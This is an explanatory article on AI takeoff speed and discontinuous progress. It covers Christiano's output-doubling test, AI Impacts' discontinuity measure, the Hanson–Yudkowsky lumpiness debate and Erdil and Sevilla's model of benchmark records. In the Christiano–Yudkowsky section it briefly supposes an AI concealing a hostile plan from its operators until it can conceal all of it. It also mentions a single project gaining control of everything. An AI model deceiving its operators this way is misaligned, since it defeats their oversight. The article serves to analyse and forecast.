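# Fast and slow AI takeoff: what the sizes of past improvements say about sudden progress

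## What takeoff speed and discontinuity mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it, or in which its effect on the world becomes overwhelming. Most writers date its start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has published research on the subject, defines as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. The end point is vaguer. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum where much of the debate has taken place, puts it at a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization. In a slow takeoff, AI has large and growing effects for years before they become overwhelming, while in a fast takeoff this intermediate stage is short or absent. Some writers call slow takeoff "soft" and fast takeoff "hard".

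Takeoff speed affects how people should prepare. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute between the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explains why. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that AI is transforming the world before the situation turns dangerous. Researchers can test systems slightly below human ability, correct what goes wrong, and bring governments in. But the outcome depends on many competing firms and states, with nobody in control of the whole. A fast takeoff gives little warning. Safety methods would have to work the first time, and whichever project came first might control everything that followed. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, says that for one party to gain a decisive advantage, there arguably has to be some large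 discontinuity on the way to AGI.

### Christiano's test of slow takeoff

If takeoff speed is loosely defined, two people can expect the same events and still disagree about whether to call the takeoff fast or slow. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* avoids this by using clock time, calling a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Takeoff speeds* (Paul Christiano, 2018) proposes a test based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should similarly come before the first two-year doubling.

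World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The test is therefore whether the economy goes through a period of growth that would be extraordinary today before it reaches the stage that everyone would call a takeoff. Suppose output in successive years is 100, 110, 130, 160, 200, 260 and 520. It doubles over the first four years and only later doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow. If the series is 100, 103, 106, 109, 113 and 226, no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast. Without the word "complete" in the definition, any four-year span that included the one-year doubling would normally count as a four-year doubling, and almost every takeoff would pass as slow.

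Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked how often past growth broke this four-to-one pattern. He found one apparent case between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. There was probably another between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though estimates for that period are sparse. He found none after 3000 BC. To the extent that such estimates can be trusted, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be very unusual.

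Both sides accept that they predict different results on this test. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky said he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, partly because he expects world output to stay near its trend until the very end.

"Slow" is a misleading word here. A five-year takeoff is slow by Christiano's test but moderate by Bostrom's. Christiano argued that AI has a larger impact sooner under a slow takeoff, because weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist, so "slow" does not imply that powerful AI is far off. Yudkowsky replied that the earlier impact follows only if one holds fixed the date when superintelligence comes within reach, and that date depends on which view is right. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues for dropping the word because people will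 predictably take it to mean longer timelines.

### Breaks, rates and calendar time

When people call progress sudden, they may mean that it breaks from its earlier trend, that it proceeds at a high rate, or that it takes little time. Progress can be sudden in one of these senses but not in another.

If a measure of AI ability has doubled every month for several years and continues to do so, it will grow 4,096-fold over the next twelve months. This progress is extremely fast but has no discontinuity, because extending the old trend would have predicted the final value exactly. Slower progress can still contain a discontinuity. Suppose a measure starts at 100, gains one unit a year for three years, leaps from 103 to 118 in the fourth year, and then gains one unit in each of the next two years. The leap is a clear discontinuity, equal to 15 years of progress at the old pace, but the measure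 rises by only 20% over the six years.

The length of a takeoff depends on the distance covered as well as the rate of progress. If "far above human level" means eight times the human value, a measure that doubles monthly gets there from human level in three months. If it means a thousand times, the same measure needs about ten months. Two forecasters who agree about the rate of progress can give different lengths for takeoff because they define "far above human level" differently.

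Whether progress counts as continuous can also depend on which quantity is measured, because steady progress on one measure may have very uneven effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. IQ grew by the same factor in both years, so a plot of its growth rate would show no break, while a plot of the effects on society would show a very large one.

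Research feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, raises a similar difficulty. AI Impacts does not strictly count it as a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if growth sped up enough, it would look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

Christiano's test does not match any one of the three meanings exactly. It compares rates of growth, but it also guarantees some calendar time because it requires a complete four-year doubling. It allows jumps in AI ability itself, since output could still rise gradually if firms took years to put a large jump to use.

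### How to measure a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of many technologies, provides the most developed measure of discontinuity. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years earlier the advance arrived than the old trend implied.

In the group's own example, the last known value of some technology was 600 units, five years ago, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, and at 2 units a year that is 100 years of progress. Five years have actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general:

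size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, so this one falls just short of large.

The subtraction excludes progress that only catches up with the earlier trend. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, if a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the progress expected of that century at once, the jump does not count as a discontinuity. The group also leaves out points with fewer than two predecessors, since they have no earlier trend to break. It treats the first appearance of something separately, because going from zero to one counts as infinitely many years of progress by this arithmetic, which is not very informative.

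The size of a discontinuity in years depends on the earlier rate of progress. If the technology in the example had been gaining 40 units a year, the same 200 units in five years would have been exactly on trend, and the discontinuity would have been zero. Because AI trends are steep, an advance that seems spectacular may amount to only a few months of progress at the earlier rate. A trivial advance may amount to decades if it is on a neglected measure. In the group's chess example, programs made a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years of earlier progress, which is below the group's threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

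The calculation also depends on whether the researchers treat earlier progress as linear (a fixed amount each year) or exponential (a fixed percentage), and on where they start the relevant period. If the 600-unit technology had been growing by a third of a percent a year instead of by 2 units, the discontinuity would be about 81 years. The difference is small here, but it can be decisive when the gaps are longer or the history is less regular. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the example of the industrial revolution: technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the earlier century would have been badly wrong. To limit the problem, AI Impacts marks a discontinuity as "robust" only when a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. When growth seems to have entered a faster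 phase, the group generally starts a new trend at the third point, so it takes two leaps in a row to replace the old trend.

That last rule reflects the difference between an outlying record and a trend break, which is a lasting change in the level or slope of progress. A trend break changes what one should expect from then on, but an outlying record may be a one-off.

### Records and the size of improvements

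Much of the evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score successive systems. A record is a result that beats all earlier results on a benchmark, and the improvement size is the difference between one record and the next. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied records both on benchmarks and in speedrunning, where players compete to finish a computer game as quickly as possible. They split forecasting into two questions, when the next record will come and how large the improvement will be, and focus mostly on the second.

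Percentage points are a poor measure of the size of an improvement. A system that cuts its error rate from 50% to 40% removes a fifth of its errors, and one that goes from 11% to 1% removes ten-elevenths of them, but both improve by ten points. Erdil and Sevilla therefore convert error rates to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the error rate and p/(1−p) is the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. An error rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2, and 1% has about −4.6. On this scale, the step from 50% to 40% has a size of 0.41 and the step from 11% to 1% has a size of 2.5, about six times as large.

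Improvements vary greatly in size, and the shape of their distribution determines how often large ones occur. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), very large values are extremely rare. If improvements averaged 0.1 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1, an improvement of 0.8 would be seven standard deviations above the average and would in practice never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are far more common.

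One such distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. A standard deviation is then a factor to multiply or divide by, rather than an amount to add or subtract as in a normal distribution. If the median improvement is 0.1 and that factor is two, about two-thirds of improvements fall between 0.05 and 0.2. In a power-law tail, which is heavier still, the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a fixed power of that size, so each doubling of the size divides the chance by the same factor. The table compares the lognormal above with a power-law tail in which that factor is four. The numbers are invented, and chosen so that the two agree at 0.4.

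| Improvement larger than | Lognormal | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 176 |
| 1.6 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 700 |
| 3.2 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,800 |

Someone who had seen only a few dozen improvements would struggle to tell these two distributions apart, even though they differ by a factor of more than a thousand for the largest jump in the table.

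Power-law decay, unlike a power-law tail, describes the typical improvement. Its size shrinks as a fixed power of the number of earlier records. If the power is −1, the typical improvement after 100 records is a hundredth of what it was at the start; if it is −0.5, it is a tenth. Power-law decay doesn't determine how far individual improvements stray from the typical one. A benchmark could have power-law decay with almost no scatter, which would let a forecaster rule out a large late jump. It could also have a power-law tail and no decay, so that an enormous improvement remained possible after every record. Erdil and Sevilla's model has power-law decay but no power-law tail. It uses a lognormal for the scatter, so the residuals, the gaps between observed and predicted improvements, follow a bell curve once both are on a logarithmic scale.

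These distinctions matter for takeoff because arguments for a sudden takeoff often rely on a single very large advance, such as an insight that turns systems of limited use into systems far beyond human ability. Erdil and Sevilla undertook their study partly because discontinuities seem to them central to the difference between slow and hard takeoff. If the improvements recorded so far come from a thin-tailed distribution, such an advance would have to be unlike anything in the data, and those who expect it would need some special reason to do so. A heavy tail would make it less surprising, even after a long run of small steps. The sizes of improvements alone don't determine the speed of takeoff, however, because a hundred improvements of 0.1 within a month move a benchmark as far as one improvement of 10.

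## Whether AI progress comes in a few large pieces or many small ones

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the sizes of AI advances on a blog they shared. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected AI to "go foom", meaning that one system would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. Hanson also expected rapid change once AI could replace most human workers, but he thought it would spread across the world rather than start from one dominant system. Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are.

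He later called this lumpiness. Progress is lumpy if a few large advances account for much of it. A team that finds a large enough advance might jump far ahead of its rivals. If progress comes in small pieces that many teams find, no single discovery puts any team far ahead.

Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get, as Hanson explained in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). Suppose that human-level AI will take 200 years on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is half a percent, and the chance within ten years is about 5%. If it instead depends on 100 pieces, which researchers find one after another at an average of two years each, the average is still 200 years. But the total falls within 20 years of that average about two-thirds of the time, and the chance of finishing within a decade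 is practically zero.

### Hanson's evidence from innovation and citations

Hanson argues from innovation in general, where he says research clearly finds that most of the value lies in many small advances. He sees the same pattern in computer science and AI. In 2016 he added that most innovation comes from detailed practice rather than targeted research. Large insights do occur, but they usually need many small matching ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. One of his examples is the performance of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. It rises unevenly, but the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total gain. He accepts some exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

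Small advances can account for most of the value even if one advance is much larger than the rest. If 990 advances add one unit each and a single advance adds 110, the small ones supply 90% of the value, yet whoever makes the large one gains as much as 110 small advances would bring. To rule out foom, Hanson therefore needs to know how large the largest advances are, as well as whether small ones supply most of the value.

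In 2018 Hanson proposed a test based on citations, in answer to Yudkowsky's question about what could change his mind before the world ended. Researchers cite important papers more often, so if a few large advances dominate a field, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. Hanson relied on a paper in *Science* which found that most disciplines follow the same roughly lognormal curve once each paper's citation count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 is equivalent to one with 15 citations in a field that averages 3, and about the same share of papers does that well in both fields. If machine learning were much lumpier than other research, its curve should have a longer tail. Hanson thought there was enough data to see this even if the field had become lumpy only in the previous five years.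 He predicted that the curve would look much like the others, but did not run the test himself.

Hanson later cautioned that citations might track only the rank of an advance within its field. If the best paper of the year always collected 1,000 citations and the next best 500, no matter how far apart they were in importance, a field with one giant advance would have the same citation curve as a field of near-equal advances. Hanson thought this unlikely, and said he would want clear evidence that fields differ greatly in lumpiness before he believed it. He also suggested checking whether patent values and citations are more unequal in computing and AI than elsewhere, but again gave no figures. Monetary values would preserve the differences in size that ranks lose.

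In the *Science* paper's model, a paper is more likely to gain a citation if it already has many. Some of the inequality in citations therefore comes from citing habits, which could be similar across fields even if the sizes of advances are not. So a citation distribution for machine learning that resembled those of other fields would support Hanson only weakly, while an unusually long tail would be stronger evidence against him.

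Even a clear result from Hanson's test would show only whether machine learning is unusual among research fields, not whether the usual lumpiness is enough for foom, with one team pulling far ahead. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the term, raises the question of whether typical lumpiness might already be enough. If citations follow a lognormal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of three, the top 1% of papers receive about 11% of all citations, and the top 10% receive about 43%. A reader might call that smooth because the top 1% receive a small part of the total, or lumpy because they receive about eleven times an equal share.

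### AlphaGo Zero as a large advance

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a large advance is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. The earlier AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, and it trained on human experts' games before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, with no hand-designed features and no human games to learn from. It learned which moves tended to win by playing itself, so each round of play started from a stronger player. After three days it had passed human level, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to that time.

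In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. As he understood it, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies to matter more than a system's basic architecture. But DeepMind, a single laboratory without a large market of suppliers, had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the design, and produced a better player. Go programs had also gone from being no match for professionals to being far beyond them in about two years, although none of them had redesigned itself. Yudkowsky's own case for fast progress had relied mainly on self-improvement, and he concluded that reality was more extreme than his position. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience.

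Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Sorting algorithms are better at ordering lists, and linear regression is better at some kinds of prediction, yet neither brought general AI close. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Software that handles a wide range of problems usually combines many of these tools, and programmers spend most of their effort managing the resulting complexity. A team could set off a fast takeoff by finding the last simple tool only if a few obvious combinations of simple tools were then enough for nearly every task in the economy. Hanson doubted that they would be, though he agreed that neither view was easy to disprove. Some readers thought he underrated AlphaGo Zero, because its method had replaced complicated detail instead of adding to it.

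His other reply was that a single large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur, and he thought the same was true of a single large advance in AI. If 10 of the last 1,000 advances were large, another large one makes it 11 of 1,001, which raises the estimated frequency only from 1% to 1.1%. Two in a row would be stronger evidence that large advances had become more common, because at a frequency of 1% the chance that the next two are both large is one in 10,000. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo did look like a lump, but one in line with the previous 70 years of innovation in computing.

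This reply works only if modern machine learning should be grouped with those 70 years. Someone who thinks that neural networks changed the field has a much shorter record to estimate from. If one of the last 20 advances was large, another large one makes it two of 21, and the estimated share of large advances nearly doubles.

Daniel Kokotajlo later proposed a candidate for the second lump in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that much the same could be said of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They combined a simple, standard network design with a lot of computing power, and beat many specialised programs on tasks they had not been specially trained for. This resemblance doesn't show how far the models were above the earlier trend. AI Impacts said it would expect more discontinuities around AGI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure that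 people had already worked to improve. It had not investigated whether AlphaZero, a related program that learned several games, met that condition.

Later language models do not settle the dispute, because their history fits either view. The transformer, the network design behind them, was a simple idea with very large consequences, but much of the later progress came from more computing power and many engineering changes. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which reviews incidental predictions from the original debate, judges that Hanson probably did a little better than Yudkowsky.

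### Christiano's argument from slightly worse versions

Paul Christiano reaches a conclusion similar to Hanson's by considering what developers can build. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, and if it is nearly as useful, someone will probably build it first. A system somewhat less capable than AGI should therefore appear earlier and have almost as large an impact. The last step to AGI would then be modest, which is why he expects a slow takeoff. Christiano thinks this argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

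Competition strengthens the case for many small pieces. In a discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano said that making a technology valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that larger returns attract more people to do it. The more people have searched a field, the less likely it is that a small, easy idea with enormous consequences remains to be found. The Wright brothers could get ahead with a tiny team because the first aeroplanes were not worth much, so few others were trying to build them. Christiano expects large industries such as machine learning and semiconductors to advance more regularly.

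Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first but denies that they must have a large impact. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argued that a system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in Go. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. An ability may matter only once it is complete. For example, an AI that can conceal only 95% of a hostile plan from its operators has reason not to act until it can conceal all of it.

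The company example is weaker than the one about Go. Amazon is worth so much partly because it beat its competitors, so its market value is a poor measure of how much better its technology was. In Go, playing strength is the ability the developers were trying to improve. Christiano and Yudkowsky later discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view as applied to current AI. But he had trouble working out how many frames an earlier program, MuZero, would have needed, and without that number nobody can tell how large the improvement was.

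On crowding, Yudkowsky agreed that technologies often take a lot of work, but replied that core research groups often work poorly with more than about 50 people. He added that Christiano must assume developers' spending on the way to AGI will bring large benefits before they reach it. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

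Another reply in the online debate is that even if advances rarely overtake everything else, a rare one can still decide the outcome if the impact of new technologies has a heavy tail. If one advance in 1,000 makes competing methods obsolete, a field that produces 100 advances a year will see such an advance about once a decade. An investor in horses in the late nineteenth century could have pointed to a long history of gradual change in transport and still lost their investment when cars replaced horses.

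Those who expect gradual progress answer that cars were poor for many years before they displaced horses. New methods generally start out worse than the ones they replace, and people in a large industry notice them and invest before they become better. Anyone who followed cars as well as horses would have had plenty of warning. The other side responds that early cars had little effect on the horse trade, so the change was still abrupt for anyone who depended on that trade.

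The heavy-tail reply therefore shows that a decisive jump could follow a mostly gradual history, but not that the sizes of AI improvements have a heavy enough tail to make one likely.

### Thresholds without large insights

A sudden jump in ability might not require a large insight. *Lumpiness* contrasts two ways many small insights could lead to advanced AI. Each might make the system a little better, as Hanson seems to imagine, or most might make almost no visible difference until the last one is in place, like the final gear in a machine.

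A reader commenting on Hanson's post gave the first nuclear bomb as an example of many small improvements adding up to a sudden jump. Each improvement on its own left the maximum yield of a nuclear device at zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons of TNT. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the first nuclear reactor. The pile was already almost critical an hour before it reached the critical point, but the earlier systems produced little net power because a chain reaction dies away below that point and grows only above it.

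If AI has a threshold of this kind, the last improvement before the jump could be minor. A list of insights ranked by importance would not reveal the threshold, and neither would a graph of the final ability, which would stay at zero until the jump. Unlike an unfinished bomb, though, current AI systems already do useful work, and their scores on many tasks have risen for years. A threshold would have to involve a further ability that these tasks don't measure, or a use that becomes possible only above a certain level of performance.

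AI Impacts replies that when passing a threshold is valuable, investors will often smooth out the jump in value for money. In its example, present guns fire bullets at only 100 metres a second, but a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel slightly faster than 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to pass that threshold, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Value for money would not jump much, though bullet speed might jump a great deal. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since explosive power per unit of mass rose suddenly but cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and says it does not know how well supported it is.

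The reply depends on developers knowing roughly where the threshold is. If they discover it only by crossing it, they cannot spend the extra money in advance. The reply also doesn't rule out a sudden jump in technical performance, which could be dangerous even if the system were so expensive that its economic value rose smoothly.

Competition with humans might create a threshold specific to AI, because a system that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better could suddenly become much more valuable. AI Impacts answers that people differ in skill and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. It would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little on some dimension that matters for almost every task.

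### Reasons to treat AGI as an exception

Large discontinuities in technology are rare, so AI Impacts looked for reasons to expect one near AGI. It found none of them convincing, but it considers the question open.

In the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, Rob Bensinger and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether this starting point makes sense. Bensinger imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics would one day allow bombs that could destroy cities. He argued that people should study the relevant physics to estimate whether such a bomb would also ignite the atmosphere, since they would learn almost nothing from the gradual growth of boats and buildings. Forecasters, in his view, should likewise ask what general intelligence can do, especially since humans have already used it to take over the world.

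Shah thought the history of other technologies still gave a sensible starting estimate. If one technology in 20 had caused an immediate large jump in impact, he would start at 5% and revise that as he learned more. Entirely new physics would be a good reason to revise it for the bomb, but he saw no comparable reason for AI. He suspected the real disagreement was over whether general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do. If it is, the record of earlier AI systems is a poor guide to the first AGI, but that record is much more informative if AGI is a larger version of existing AI.

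#### Human evolution

Humans are closely related to chimpanzees but have had far more effect on the world, which suggests that a small change in a mind can greatly increase its abilities. Yudkowsky infers that there are places in the space of possible designs where one can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

Christiano and AI Impacts reply that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which chimpanzees manage reasonably well, and not for things like science, at which humans now excel. AI developers will try to make every generation of systems useful, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee should be much more useful than an actual chimpanzee. Yudkowsky objects that evolution did not optimize humans for science either, yet the changes that made them human enabled them to do it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other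 animals)* agrees that such simple changes probably existed, but says the question is whether AI researchers would fail to find them. A simple change produces a late jump only if developers overlook it until their systems are already powerful.

It is also unclear how much of human success comes from individual intelligence. Hanson attributes much of it to culture, which lets people accumulate knowledge, and reads the research on human uniqueness as showing several modest changes to the brain. He told AI Impacts that evidence that human brains differ importantly in architecture from those of other primates could change his view. AI Impacts would find the argument more persuasive if individual humans proved radically better than apes at mental skills that evolution had plausibly favoured, and if those skills explained human success better than the sharing of ideas. It also wants to know how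 strongly brain size affects particular abilities, because a large effect would support a related argument that more hardware could greatly improve an AI. Even then, progress would jump only if the opportunity to add hardware arose suddenly, since developers would otherwise already be using as much as was worthwhile.

#### One simple algorithm

Intelligence might depend on one simple method. One reason to think so is that evolution produced human intelligence relatively quickly. Some people also think that the mental operations needed for Go are most of what many other intellectual tasks require. Discovering such a method could bring enormous progress at once, but if researchers already have it and lack only hardware, progress might instead be continuous as computing power grows.

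AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. To accept the argument, it would need a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities that its own search of the past missed.

Once developers have such a program, they could run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts does not think copying can create a discontinuity by itself, because most software is easy to copy and each new program normally replaces a slightly worse one already in wide use. If the first AGI were far better than its predecessors, copying could greatly amplify the jump, but something else would have caused the jump.

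#### Starting high

The first version of a technology can already be large in some respect. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a series of tiny ones first. AGI might similarly go straight from having no value to having a high value on some measure that matters to society.

AI Impacts answers that important new abilities nearly always improve some older, broader measure. If an AI suddenly gained a trait that could transform the economy, people would suddenly get better at turning resources into profit, an ability with a long history. The argument it is answering would be more persuasive if someone found a technology that started high on an important measure without causing a jump in a broader one. Evidence that technologies that eventually become very valuable tend to start high would also help, as would a specific reason to expect this of AGI.

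#### Uneven skills

A machine that replaces a person must be good enough at every necessary part of the job. By the time it reaches that level on its weakest skill, it may be far above human level on others. A self-driving car that is safe in all conditions might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety could improve abruptly when such cars became common. The first AI to match people across most tasks might bring many such jumps at once.

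However, new machines often replace old methods, and AI Impacts sees no sign that this frequently produces large discontinuities. People also usually start using a machine for the parts of a job it does well before it can do the whole job, as drivers did with computer navigation. This does not work for every skill, since a human driver cannot use a computer's speed while still steering. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if it had overlooked a pattern of such jumps in other technologies, or if there were a reason to expect them from AGI in particular even though people could use many of its skills earlier.

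## A statistical model of record improvements

The dispute over lumpiness has relied mostly on examples, such as AlphaGo Zero and the first nuclear bomb. Erdil and Sevilla, then at the research group Epoch AI, tried to measure the sizes of improvements. They collected series of records, fitted an equation to the improvements, and used it to predict later ones. Their coefficients describe an earlier period of AI research, because their AI data end in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Nobody appears to have published a refit to newer records.

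### Why they started with speedrunning

AI benchmarks are difficult to use in a model of this kind because their improvements have no common unit. One benchmark measures points in a game, and another measures the share of images a system labels correctly. Most benchmarks also have short histories. The longest series in the AI data had 14 successive best results, and so only 13 improvements.

Speedrunning avoids both problems. Every record is a time, and the website speedrun.com keeps long, dated lists of records for each category (a game played under an agreed set of rules). Erdil and Sevilla used every category among the 100 most popular games that had at least 50 world records by October 2022. This gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records. A larger set of 53 categories gave much the same results. Both sets favour games in which players kept finding improvements, since a game that reached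 its practical minimum after 20 records would not have qualified.

Improvements in these series shrink in a regular way. When both the average improvement and the number of earlier records are on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, as they should under power-law decay. The scatter around the line is about as wide for late records as for early ones. The equation for this pattern is

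log log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = α + β log t + ε

where Rₜ is the t-th record in a category. If the record falls from 100 minutes to 90, the ratio is 1.11 and its logarithm is 0.105. This inner logarithm measures relative improvement, so a cut from 100 seconds to 90 counts the same. The outer logarithm puts large and small improvements on a scale where doubling always covers the same distance.

On the right-hand side, α sets the typical size of the first improvement, because log t is zero when t is 1. The coefficient β determines how quickly improvements shrink. Each time the number of records doubles, the typical improvement changes by a factor of 2^β. The last term, ε, adds the lognormal scatter around the typical size.

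For the first 50 records in each category, the average α was −2.484 and the average β was −0.934. With these values, the typical first improvement shortens a run by 8%, the tenth by 1%, and the forty-ninth by 0.2%.

### Random effects and the speedrunning forecasts

Each category has its own α and β. In a random effects model, these coefficients are draws from normal distributions that all the categories share. A category with few records therefore gets a forecast close to the overall average, and its own records count for more as they accumulate. The model is a compromise between fitting each category separately, which gives a very unreliable line when there are only a handful of records, and fitting one line to all categories, which would give a game with unusually large improvements the same forecast as any other.

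To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and predicted the remaining 1,481 improvements. Its mean L2 error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 3.20%, compared with 3.33% for a forecast of no change. The gain looks small because this measure is dominated by a few very large improvements that no method predicted. The L1 error, which is the average miss, was 0.59% for the model and 0.77% for the no-change forecast, a reduction of almost a quarter. The model did better than the no-change forecast in nearly every case, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

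A forecast of no change is easy to beat here, because every item in the test was an improvement. A moving average of each category's recent improvements was harder to beat. It scored 3.32% even after the researchers tuned it with hindsight, but the data were too noisy to establish that the random effects model was better. The moving average also had an advantage, because it used every record before the one it was predicting, while the random effects model used only the first ten.

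Sharing information across categories helped most when data were scarce. With three records per category to learn from, the random effects model had an L2 error of 3.29%, compared with 3.54% for separate fits. With 30 records, the separate fits were slightly better.

The researchers also predicted what each record would be eight weeks later. This required predicting when records would fall as well as by how much, so they added a simple regression on the gaps between records. The error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for predicting no change. No change is a fairer baseline here, since a record may well stand for eight weeks.

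### The equation for AI benchmarks

The AI data came from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results from published research. Erdil and Sevilla kept only metrics that run from 0% to 100%, such as accuracy, and converted them all to error rates. This left 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, an average of 3.6 each. The paper describes these as benchmarks with eight or more records, which is hard to reconcile with that average, so the count of eight may include results that set no record.

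For error rates, the improvement is the difference in log-odds:

log(L(Rₜ) − L(Rₜ₊₁)) = α + β log t + ε, where L(p) = log(p/(1−p))

The right-hand side is the same as before. On the left-hand side, the difference in log-odds replaces the logarithm of the ratio, so we take only one more logarithm. The difference and the logarithm it replaces are almost equal when error rates are low, so cutting errors from 2% to 1% counts about the same as halving a race time.

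The fit used benchmarks with at least three improvements and left out the last improvement on each for testing. That left 967 improvements on 254 benchmarks, an average of 3.8 per benchmark. The average α was −1.545, and the estimate of β was −0.573, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.69 to −0.46.

In this fit, only α differs between benchmarks. The researchers used the same β for all of them because letting it vary did not improve the model and made the fitting less stable. If the first three improvements on a benchmark are all twice as large as the average would suggest, the model treats much of the difference as luck and raises its forecast for the next improvement by only about 27%. After twelve such improvements, it would raise the forecast by about 60%.

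If the best system on an average benchmark gets half the answers wrong, its log-odds are 0. The median first improvement is exp(−1.545) = 0.21, which lowers the error rate to 44.7%. The second is 2^−0.573 = 0.67 times as large, or 0.14, and lowers the error rate to 41.2%. The third and fourth are 0.11 and 0.10, which lower it to 38.5% and then 36.2%. After ten median improvements, it is 27.3%.

A real benchmark would probably improve faster than this. Improvement sizes follow a lognormal distribution, so occasional large improvements raise the average to about 1.8 times the median. Ten improvements of average size would reduce the error rate to about 15%.

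On the improvements held back for testing, the model had an L2 error of 16.9%, against 24.0% for predicting no change. This reduction in error is much larger than in speedrunning, but the researchers again knew that every case was an improvement, so a forecast of zero was bound to be wrong. A moving average of earlier improvements would have been a more demanding comparison, but the paper doesn't include one for the AI data because the series were too short to construct a good one. The test therefore shows that the sizes of improvements are partly predictable, but not that power-law decay makes them predictable.

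The researchers also tried exponential decay, in which the typical improvement is a fixed fraction of the one before, by replacing log t with t in the equation. The error was 17.3%, too close to the power-law result for them to tell which form of decay was right. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that the evidence for power-law decay on AI benchmarks is not definitive.

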